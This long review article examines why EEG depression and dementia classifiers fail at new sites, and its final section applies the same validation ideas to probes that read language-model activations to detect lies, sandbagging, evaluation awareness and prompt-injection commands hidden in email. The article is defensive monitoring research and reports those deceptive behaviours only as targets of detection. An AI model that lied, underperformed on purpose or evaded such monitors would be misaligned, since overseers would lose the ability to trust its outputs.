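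The internal AUCs here are far below the 0.95 or more that depression classifiers reach on the Malaysian recordings, but they held up at new centres, while most of the depression scores didn't. A high score within one collection is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier will work elsewhere. It probably matters more whether the disorder changes the EEG in the same way everywhere. Belloli and colleagues attribute their result to widespread, well-defined electrical changes in Alzheimer's disease. Individual markers of depression, by contrast, are small or inconsistent.

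The dementia classifiers also did worse on the more useful task of detecting mild cognitive impairment, which sometimes precedes dementia. AUC was 0.52 within the Colombian centre, and a classifier trained there reached 0.57 in Turkey. Early or ambiguous cases were hard to tell from healthy people even with several hundred participants, which is discouraging for the harder psychiatric distinctions.

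### Bipolar disorder

There is almost no external evidence for EEG classifiers of bipolar disorder. Hwang and colleagues compared it with depression but had no second cohort, and most other studies don't make that comparison. Yang, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the efficacy of three classical EEG paradigms*, compared 28 patients with 42 healthy controls. *Explainable AI for Bipolar Disorder Diagnosis Using Hjorth Parameters* also uses healthy controls, with a leave-one-subject-out test. It cites an earlier study in which people with bipolar disorder and people with borderline personality disorder both differed from healthy people but had overlapping EEG patterns. A classifier trained to distinguish either group from healthy controls might therefore flag both.

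A meta-analysis, *AI at the Bedside of Psychiatry* (Daescu, Daescu and colleagues, 2026), looks more encouraging. The researchers searched for classifiers that separate bipolar disorder from unipolar depression at the first episode. They pooled six studies and obtained an AUC of 0.84 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.90). When they dropped two studies at high risk of data leakage, the AUC was 0.83 according to the abstract but 0.80 according to the results section.

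None of the six studies used EEG, although the search allowed it. Four used magnetic resonance imaging, one used clinical records with routine blood tests, and one used RNA in the blood. The pooled figure suggests that some kinds of data can help with the distinction, but it provides no evidence on whether EEG can.

The average is also an unreliable summary of the classifiers it does cover. Chance would not explain about 86% of the variation between the results (a statistic called *I*²). Converted back from the scale of the analysis, the range that the team expects for a new study runs from an AUC of about 0.52, which is near guessing, to 0.97, which is near perfect. When a study reported several models and named no main one, Daescu and colleagues took the one with the highest test AUC, which pushes the average up. The small change after dropping two studies does not show that leakage is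 harmless, because the four that remained gave a wide interval (0.68 to 0.88) and differ from the excluded ones in much more than leakage.

### When the label itself changes

External tests can also fail because the outcome being predicted is unstable. Ning, Sun and colleagues (2026, *Complexity of resting cortical activity predicts neurophysiological responses to theta-burst stimulation*) gave healthy adults bursts of magnetic pulses over the motor cortex and tried to predict from resting EEG whether this would strengthen or weaken the cortex's response to a test pulse. The best model had an AUC of 0.838 in cross-validation on the first visits and 0.486 on the second visits, although most of the participants were the same.

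The EEG hardly changed between visits, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.83 for the strength of the frequency bands. The response to stimulation had an intraclass correlation of 0.05, and only about half of the participants responded in the same direction both times. A model that makes the same prediction for a person at both visits must be wrong once if the person's label has changed, so even a perfect score on the first visit would fall to about 50% on the second. Choosing the best of many models probably inflated the first score as well. When the team trained on both visits of one cohort and tested on another, AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.611, with an interval that included 0.5.

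Psychiatric diagnoses are more stable than this, but clinicians often disagree about them. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of patients on whom two clinicians agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the field trials for DSM-5, which Regier and colleagues reported in 2013, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patients. Kappa was 0.28 for major depressive disorder and 0.56 for bipolar I disorder. Olbrich and colleagues, who carried out the six-dataset study, cite a range of 0.28 to 0.60 for depression and argue that their modest accuracy is realistic for this reason.

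Suppose that half of the patients have a disorder, and that each clinician is right with probability *a*, independently of the other and equally often for people with and without it. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so *p*ₒ = *a*² + (1 − *a*)², and chance agreement is one half. Kappa then equals (2*a* − 1)², which gives

*a* = (1 + √κ)/2.

A kappa of 0.28 corresponds to clinicians who are right 76% of the time, and a kappa of 0.56 to clinicians who are right 87% of the time. A classifier that detected the disorder perfectly would therefore match one clinician's labels only 76% or 87% of the time. If a classifier scored 95% against such labels, either it was also predicting the clinicians' mistakes or the test was flawed.

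This ceiling applies to ordinary patients but not to most published EEG samples, which exclude most doubtful cases by comparing clear-cut patients with healthy volunteers. In the Taiwanese study, for example, two psychiatrists confirmed each depression diagnosis. A classifier can therefore exceed 90% accuracy on such a sample, but it couldn't be expected to match clinicians' diagnoses that often for people who come to a clinic with an uncertain diagnosis.

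Random errors in the labels don't necessarily ruin the training. If they are unrelated to the EEG, they partly cancel out over many patients, and the classifier could in principle become more accurate than the clinicians who labelled its examples. But a test that used the same kind of label would mark the classifier wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with a clinician. Systematic errors are worse because the classifier can learn them. If clinicians tend to miss past hypomania in a certain kind of patient, the classifier may learn to call those patients unipolar too.

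Following patients for longer gives better labels, as in the study by Hwang and colleagues, where 16 patients' diagnoses later changed to bipolar disorder. A classifier that predicted all 16 changes would have matched only 76 of the 92 original labels, an accuracy of 83%, while one that reproduced the original labels would have scored 100% and missed all 16 patients the test was meant to find.

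## Explanations of what a classifier relies on

A classifier that detects sedatives can have the same accuracy as one that detects depression, so many teams publish an explanation of which inputs influenced their classifier's answers. If such explanations work, researchers could use them to check whether a classifier recognises individuals or medication before recruiting patients at a second hospital.

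### SHAP and saliency maps

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides a single prediction into contributions from the inputs. For a classifier *f* and a person with *d* features *x*, it writes the output as

*f*(*x*) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_*d*,

where φ₀ is a baseline, usually the average output, and each other φ is the contribution of one feature. In a depression classifier, a positive contribution moves the output towards "depressed".

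The calculation comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Suppose a classifier uses alpha and beta power, and its average output is 0.5. With one patient's alpha value and other people's beta values, the output averages 0.6. With the patient's beta value and other people's alpha values, it averages 0.7, and with both of the patient's values it is 0.9. Adding the patient's alpha value first raises the output by 0.1, and adding it after beta raises it by 0.2, so alpha's contribution is the average, 0.15. Beta's contribution, calculated the same way, is 0.25. Adding both contributions to the average output of 0.5 gives the patient's output of 0.9. Twenty features have over a million possible combinations, so a common version, Kernel SHAP, tries only some of them and estimates the contributions.

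Saliency maps are more common for networks that take in images or raw signals. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel or voltage reading changed slightly. Colouring each input by its gradient gives a map of where the network is most sensitive.

### Why a leaked pattern can look like a biomarker

Both methods describe the classifier, but they don't show whether the pattern it uses exists in new people or why that pattern is associated with the diagnosis.

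A network that recognises the 40 people whose labels a researcher decided by coin toss must do so from something in their EEG. That could be the strength of ordinary frequency bands, which Ugail, Wirt and Howard used to identify people. SHAP would then correctly show that the network relied on theta, alpha and beta power. Because none of these inputs is labelled as identity, the list would look like a set of depression markers.

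A researcher could also find published support for almost any list of important features. Heitmann and colleagues counted four studies that found higher alpha power in depressed patients and four that found lower. An explanation can also rank a feature highly when that feature was selected by luck. Zhang and colleagues used every participant's diagnosis to pick a gamma measure as the strongest of 2,494 candidates, and SHAP then ranked it first among their three features.

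### An explained network with 98% accuracy

Khaleghi, Cakir and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable deep learning for depression detection in neurological patients using EEG signals*, combined a convolutional network with SHAP. (This is a different team from the one that studied adolescents with bipolar disorder.) They used a public file of EEG features from 232 patients with neurological conditions, half of them depressed. The file has no information on how clinicians diagnosed the depression, or on the patients' age, sex, neurological diagnosis or medication.

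The team held out 30% of the data, or 70 patients, for testing. If each row of the file is a different patient, no patient can be in both the training and test sets, which rules out identity confounding, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to check this. The team also reduced the features to 21 principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the original features, and they describe this step before the split. If they calculated the components from all 232 patients, a little information about the test patients leaked into the inputs, though probably not enough to matter much.

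Khaleghi and colleagues may have introduced a far more serious problem when they combined values from six brain regions. They write that they did this "based on depression diagnosis", taking the highest value for some features and the lowest for others. They probably mean that they chose one rule for each feature, according to whether they expected it to rise or fall in depression, and applied it to everyone. If they instead used different rules for depressed and non-depressed patients, they built the diagnosis into the inputs, and the accuracy doesn't show that the classifier can detect depression from EEG.

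The accuracy is also unclear. The paper gives 98.0%, but it reports two errors among the 70 test patients, which would make the accuracy 97.1%. No whole number of correct answers out of 70 gives 98.0%.

SHAP assigned contributions to the 21 components, and the team used each component's weights to trace these contributions back to the original features. The most influential were the ratio of delta to alpha waves and the strength of theta waves, which the team calls clinically meaningful. But theta also rises with drowsiness. Medication is another possible cause. The team notes that levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug, has been linked to depression in up to 22% of patients. If the depressed patients took such drugs more often, a network could detect the drugs' effects on the EEG, but SHAP would still list only EEG features.

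The paper's four example patients also don't fit its account of depression. The values appear to be rescaled, since the paper reports a negative ratio of wave strengths, and a raw ratio can't be negative. Mobility measures how quickly the signal changes, and complexity measures how irregular its shape is.

| Feature | Expected in depression | Two non-depressed patients | Two depressed patients |
|---|---|---|---|
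| Delta/alpha ratio | Higher | 0.30, 0.25 | −0.25, −0.30 |
| Theta strength | Higher | −0.40, −0.35 | 0.50, 0.45 |
| Mobility | Lower | −0.20, −0.10 | 0.40, 0.50 |
| Complexity | Lower | 0.10, 0.15 | −0.10, −0.15 |

The delta/alpha ratio, one of the two top-ranked features, and mobility both differ in the wrong direction. Four patients are too few to show how the groups differ overall, but the team presents the two depressed ones as typical. The network classified all four correctly, but its outputs were between 0.41 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 threshold. Khaleghi and colleagues acknowledge that such low confidence may be a sign of overfitting or poor calibration.

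The SHAP analysis therefore adds almost no evidence that this network detects depression. It is mainly useful for suggesting the hypothesis that the delta/alpha ratio differs in depression. Another team could test this in unmedicated patients with documented diagnoses.

### Testing the explanations themselves

An explanation can also have a more basic fault, which is that it hardly depends on the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. The first compares a trained image network's saliency maps before and after its weights are replaced with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. The second compares the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it classified more than 95% of its training images correctly, which it could do only by memorising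 them.

Maps of the plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, barely changed even when every weight was random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture and needs no training.

Two popular methods, integrated gradients and a related one, multiply the gradient by the image, so the image shows in the resulting map regardless of what the network has learned. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's top layers, the signs of the contributions became unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of a bird remained visible. They warned that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate explanations even if the network had been trained on random labels.

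*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. In an image with a single object, a trained and an untrained network may give similar maps because there is only one thing to highlight. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to programs that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the weight test to check a new image classifier.

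An explanation method that passes these tests can still make an EEG classifier with data leakage look sound, because it will accurately show the features the classifier uses to recognise individual people. As in the label test, an EEG team could retrain its network on shuffled diagnoses, repeat the SHAP analysis and check how much of the original feature ranking reappears. Khaleghi and colleagues report no such comparison.

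### Detecting identity without opening the model

The shuffling test for identity confounding in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* needs no access to a classifier's weights, only the data and the ability to retrain it. Its authors, Chaibub Neto and colleagues, illustrate it with eight people who each supply two records:

1. People 1 to 4 have the disease, and people 5 to 8 do not.
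2. Shuffle the diagnoses between people, giving both of a person's records the same new label. In one shuffle, people 1, 4, 5 and 8 become the "patients".
3. Put one record from each person in the training set and the other in the test set.
4. Train the classifier on the new labels and calculate its AUC on the test records.
5. Repeat with many other shuffles, then compare these AUCs with the one for the true diagnoses.

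If the researcher shuffles labels between people but keeps the same label on all of one person's records, a classifier that recognises people can still score well above 0.5, because each person's test label matches their training label. If the researcher shuffled the label of every record separately, recognising a person would no longer reveal the label, and the test would miss the classifier's reliance on identity.

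Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to smartphone voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without. With shuffled diagnoses, the AUCs centred on 0.95. The AUC for the true diagnoses fell in the middle of these, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about the disease. In finger-tapping data from another 22 people, the AUC for the true diagnoses was higher than nearly all of those for shuffled diagnoses, which suggests that the classifier had also learned something related to the diagnosis.

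The shuffled AUCs tended to fall as the number of people grew, as one would expect if recognising each person became harder. But the larger groups also had fewer recordings per person, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding people.

The test can't show that the additional signal comes from the disease. Shuffling the diagnoses breaks their link with medication as well as with the disease, so a classifier that detects patients' drugs would also do better with the true diagnoses than with shuffled ones.

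### Chest X-rays, where inspection helped

Inspection has been more successful with chest X-rays, where people can often see that a cue has nothing to do with disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Radiologists had reported signs of pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on images from both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems, and 0.815 on patients from the third, in Indiana. Ranking the same Mount Sinai and NIH test patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

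To test whether networks exploited this difference, Zech and colleagues put together training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rate at each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai, NIH | AUC, new patients from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9%, 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from Indiana. Another network could identify Mount Sinai and NIH images almost without error. Heat maps showed that it used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right.

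The heat maps also showed that removing the token would not have solved the problem. Of the 49 regions in each NIH image, an average of 36 were enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The team found some other cues, such as the inverted colours of images stored by emergency department scanners, only by looking through the images themselves.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) followed up their saliency maps with experiments. They trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors, with COVID-positive and COVID-negative images from different sources. The networks lost about half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image.

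DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the markers affected the output by swapping them between positive and negative images. This changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of an image, where the positive images tended to have it, also raised the predicted odds. These experiments are stronger evidence than the maps because they show that changing the cue changes the prediction.

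They also warn that an external test can miss a shortcut. Their networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at other hospitals too, so a COVID-19 classifier that relied on either might appear to generalise.

Such cues are harder to spot in EEG. Anyone can see that a metal token is not pneumonia. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes an algorithm that used rulers beside skin lesions, a cue that a dermatologist can also dismiss. But beta waves raised by a sedative or by depression may look identical in an explanation. In the EEG equivalent of the swapping experiment, a team alters one component of the signal and measures the change in output. This could show that a classifier uses beta waves, but not why patients have more of them.

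### Is tested accuracy enough?

If explanations are so unreliable, a hospital could either insist on models that people can understand or rely on testing. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for using understandable models, such as short lists of rules or simple scoring systems, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. It can also use different features from the model.

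Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simpler model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a program that used only those two factors could have made much the same predictions.

She also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate when the inputs are meaningful features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate in one Florida county. She therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) strengthens the proposal by requiring whoever deploys an opaque model to prove that no such alternative exists.

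The argument for relying on testing is that medicine often uses treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories have also led to harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. On this view, researchers should test a model on varied data and in prospective trials against usual care, and doctors should use it only for the task on which it has passed those tests. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand could harm patients.

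Most of the EEG evidence supports the case for testing. Researchers exposed the inflated scores without looking inside any network, by holding out whole people, making modelling choices using only the training data, and testing on another dataset. Simple models had inflated scores too. Ugail, Wirt and Howard's logistic regression, which is easy to inspect, had a near-perfect AUC under a segment-wise split. Zhang and colleagues chose the three features in their marker using the test people's diagnoses, but a reader could not tell this from the features. Rudin writes that an interpretable or even an explained model would have revealed the X-ray shortcut, but leaks like these come from how researchers use the data and may not be visible in the model.

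The comparison with lithium is less favourable to the EEG classifiers. Trials of lithium measure what happens to patients who take it, whereas EEG studies measure agreement with clinicians' diagnoses. A classifier that detects medication can agree with those diagnoses at many hospitals. Testing on the intended task would reveal this if the standard were strictly applied, because it requires patients who haven't yet been diagnosed or treated. Hwang and colleagues came close to such a test by using unmedicated patients, and EEG alone performed only modestly. Hardly any of the classifiers with accuracies above 95% have been tested in a comparable way.

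Rudin's position has two practical advantages here. First, simple models seem to be nearly as accurate as complex ones. On the Malaysian recordings, decision trees with five features did about as well on unseen people as the best of three convolutional networks. Second, other teams can refute a simple marker, as they did with frontal alpha asymmetry, but they can't refute a network whose weights remain unpublished.

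Knowing which inputs a classifier relies on also helps researchers choose the next test. The trees relied most on beta waves, which benzodiazepines increase, so a team could give healthy volunteers a single dose and check whether the trees classify them as depressed.

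## Classifiers trained on the internal activations of AI models

Researchers who study AI models have similar questions about their classifiers, but they need no volunteers and can produce new recordings in minutes. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that assigns a label to these activations, such as "honest" or "deceptive". Developers hope probes will catch false answers that look normal in the text.

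### How a linear probe works

A language model divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. A researcher runs the model on labelled texts and saves the list *h* from one layer, either for a single token or averaged over the tokens in the model's answer.

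A linear probe is usually a logistic regression on these numbers:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*w*·*h* + *b*)]),

where *p* is the estimated probability of deception, and *w*·*h* multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, and *b* = −0.4, the sum is 0.6 and *p* is 0.65. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, to lower the same kind of loss as in an EEG network, and leaves the language model unchanged. A simpler method sets *w* to the average activation for deceptive texts minus the average for honest ones. Either way, *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a text lies along it.

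This formula is far simpler than a convolutional network, and anyone can read its weights. But most single activations have no known meaning, so the weights don't show what the probe detects.

### What corresponds to the patient

| EEG classifier | Probe |
|---|---|
| Voltages in one segment | Activations for one text |
| Person who supplies many segments | Template, instruction or dataset that supplies many texts |
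| Diagnosis | Label such as "deceptive" |
| Drug that only patients take | Instruction to lie that only deceptive texts contain |
| Hospital | Dataset with both labels, or the language model itself |

Texts written from one template resemble each other and often share a label, as one person's EEG segments do. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on pairs of texts in which a model stated a fact, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be dishonest. The instruction alone determined the label. If a researcher splits such texts at random, the same instructions appear in the training and test data, and a probe that detects the instructions can score well without detecting dishonesty.

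The language model is harder to fit into the comparison because activations differ in number and meaning from one model to another. Researchers therefore normally train a new probe for each model. A good result on a second model shows that the training method works there too, as when an EEG team retrains its network at a second hospital, but not that a fixed probe would work on a model it wasn't trained on.

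### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the EEG split experiments. Its probes had to separate ordinary prompts from malicious ones, such as requests for harmful content or commands hidden in an email to hijack an AI agent. The 105,000 prompts came from 17 datasets, after Fomin merged two similar ones. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only ordinary ones, so a probe could label prompts from these 11 correctly just by recognising the dataset. Fomin tested the probes first with a random five-fold split, then by holding out one dataset at a time.

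| Language model | AUC, random split | AUC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A separate classifier could identify the source dataset of 89% of prompts from Llama's activations, so the probes had the information needed for identity confounding. Such confounding can't fully explain the gap between the two tests, because the gap was larger, at 12.5 points, in five datasets with a real mixture of both labels. The probes must also have learned regularities within datasets, much as seizure detectors can exploit segments from the same seizure.

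A dataset with only one label has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores of 17 separately trained probes. This weakens the measurement, because if one probe gives generally higher scores than another, pooling lowers the AUC even when each ranks prompts well. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), which uses a similar test, therefore compares methods instead of relying on absolute AUC values. Such differences in scores between probes would still cause errors for someone who deployed a probe with a fixed threshold.

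Fomin's 95% interval for the AUC of 0.912 is narrow (0.911 to 0.915) because it was calculated as if every prompt were an independent case. For a claim about new sources of prompts, the sample size is 17, the number of sources, and results varied widely among them. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in one held-out dataset and 42.8% in another. The probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none of the attacks in the first dataset. *Latent Undertow* (2026) ran the same kind of test with 29 datasets. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with about 0.01 across random folds.

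Even so, these probes kept far more of their performance than the EEG network in the Alzheimer's experiment, which dropped to chance on new people. On held-out datasets, Fomin's Llama probe detected 66.7% of commands hidden in outside data, while two existing text filters detected 37.3% and 27.4%. It also flagged 6.8% of ordinary prompts, compared with 0.4% and 3.0% for the filters. With a stricter threshold, the probe detected 53.1% of hidden commands and flagged 3.7% of ordinary prompts.

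Fomin tried seven standard remedies for the gap, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points. One removed the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect, so the signals for the dataset and for malice seem to overlap. *Prompted to Discriminate* had more success by adding a question after each prompt. On Llama, a question about intent raised the AUC on two difficult held-out datasets from about 0.80 to 0.91. It made little difference on Qwen, and another wording lowered the AUC on one dataset from 0.83 to 0.63.

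### Holding out topics, templates and instructions

In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. All three topics used the same template for lying, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template. Testing on new topics can't rule this out, just as testing an EEG classifier on new patients can't rule out that it learned to detect a faint hum on the ward where the hospital recorded all of them.

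A probe's signal sometimes disappears when researchers change the prompt template. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that probes meant to detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test mostly tracked the prompt's format. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), training on pairs that separate format from context recovered a genuine signal.

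von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, applied this idea to lying. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and two other models questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. The models answered once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of, say, a conspiracy theorist. In the first test, each answer followed the instruction that had produced it, so the instruction gave away the label. In the second, the team placed both the true and the false answer after the conspiracy theorist's instruction.

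Another experiment tested whether probes can distinguish truth from obedience to instructions. The model had to put its answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUCs for Llama.

| What the probe learned from | Own instruction | Shared instruction | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
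| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements of fact | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict given information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUC of 0.032 means the probe almost always ranked the wrong answer as more honest. It had detected a strong signal, but one closer to "follows the instruction" than to "true". The two coincide in most training data because developers train models to be honest. Some of the EEG models that Jiang and colleagues tested on a second collection were inverted in the same way.

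The new probe is also linear, and differs mainly in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues took simple true and false statements and added questions in which an instruction required the wrong answer. Obeying then meant answering falsely, so the probe couldn't substitute obedience for truth. An EEG team could do something similar by recruiting controls who take the same drugs as the patients, but this would be much harder. The perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since the team designed the training data to remove this confusion. The score of 0.976 with a shared instruction is better evidence, although ignoring obedience also helps a probe on that test. Other shortcuts probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the team's tests for specific shortcuts, but only 0.171 with a shared instruction.

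### Holding out whole kinds of lie

A developer would want a probe to catch kinds of deception missing from its training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on three others. It reached an AUC of 0.874 when a simulated trader was asked to confirm a denial of insider trading, 0.706 on the trader's initial report, and 0.606 when the model deliberately underperformed. Probes trained on each of these three scenarios reached 0.869 to 0.950.

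The activations therefore contained the information, but the role-play probe relied on other directions. Yoo and Skapars reduced the activations to 100 weighted mixtures and searched for the few that worked best on the new scenario. With about 15 of these, a probe trained only on role-play reached 0.929 on the trader's report. This is an upper limit, because the search used labels from the new scenario. Another language model then chose mixtures without those labels, using descriptions of what the mixtures seemed to represent. The resulting probe reached 0.881 on the trader's report but only 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. A low score on new cases can reflect a poorly chosen rule instead of missing information, as critics of subject-wise EEG tests have also argued.

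Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reported broader transfer in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including logic, empirical facts and fiction, worked well on the other four. But these probes did little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, when a model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them, so one direction can cover every kind in the study. This result does not show that the direction would cover a kind absent from training.

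More varied training data doesn't always help a classifier generalize. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) retrained whole language models, rather than probes, to judge whether they had lied. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on held-out kinds. Combining more datasets did not improve the AUC on held-out kinds.

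EleutherAI, a research group, describes similar results from a lie-detection contest in July 2026. Its probes often did well on the development data, then fell to chance or below on the contest's hidden data. The group later tested five of them on a wide range of datasets, and each ranked lies as significantly more honest than truths on at least one. Its best detector relied mainly on a second language model that read the text, and reached an average AUC of 0.926. Adding information from inside the model being tested raised this to 0.945.

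### Control tasks

Probe researchers have had their own version of the shuffled-diagnosis test since Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes that identify parts of speech. Such a probe could learn that the activation for "walk" goes with "verb" without using any information about the word's role in the sentence, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains. In a control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, keeps it the same wherever the word occurs, and trains a second probe on these labels. The second probe can succeed only by memorising words. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

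selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If a probe reaches 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, its selectivity is only five points, and the 97% is weak evidence about grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends the same caution, because low selectivity leaves it unclear whether the probe used the intended property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so memorising each word's label is the best strategy.

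That artificial feature is useful for identity confounding, because the aim is to measure how well a classifier can do by memorisation alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to a different source of identity. Its probes predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model recover an answer. Activations from early steps help more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising the step. One control tests for this directly by giving all activations from the same step a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same step. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this second control, by an average AUC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, so they had detected more than the step's position. In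 a study of deception, the equivalent of the first control would be to assign a random label to each template.

### Sparse autoencoders as inputs

If researchers knew what each input to a probe meant, they might be able to spot shortcuts by reading the weights. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to make this possible by rewriting the activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero:

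*z* = σ(*Wh* + *c*),

where *W* and *c* are learned numbers and σ sets weak values to zero. Fomin used one that turns Llama's 4,096 activations into 131,072 features. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name the concept it represents.

These features usually make worse inputs than the original activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, compared the two across 113 tasks. According to Fomin, the features did worse in 98% of settings. In Fomin's own test on held-out datasets, the AUC for Llama was 0.838 with the features and 0.912 without them. On Gemma-3-27B, however, the features gave higher accuracy (76.2% against 68.3%).

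The features were more useful for diagnosis. Fomin compared each feature's weight *w*ⱼ in the full probe with its weight after leaving out dataset *i*, and took the worst case:

*r*ⱼ = min over *i* of (*w*ⱼ without dataset *i*) / *w*ⱼ.

A feature with *r* near 1 is useful whichever dataset is left out. If *r* is near zero or negative, the feature's apparent usefulness came from one dataset. With a cutoff of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama (28%) counted as shortcuts. Other reasonable cutoffs gave between 14% and 56%. Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points on a scale of 100, because other features carried the same information. Identifying a shortcut was therefore not enough to remove it, as with the metal tokens in chest X-rays.

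### When is a false statement a lie?

All these tests assume the labels are correct. Clinicians often disagree about whether a patient has depression, but for deception by a model, it can be unclear what would make a label correct. A false statement may be a mistake, and calling it a lie requires evidence that the model believed otherwise.

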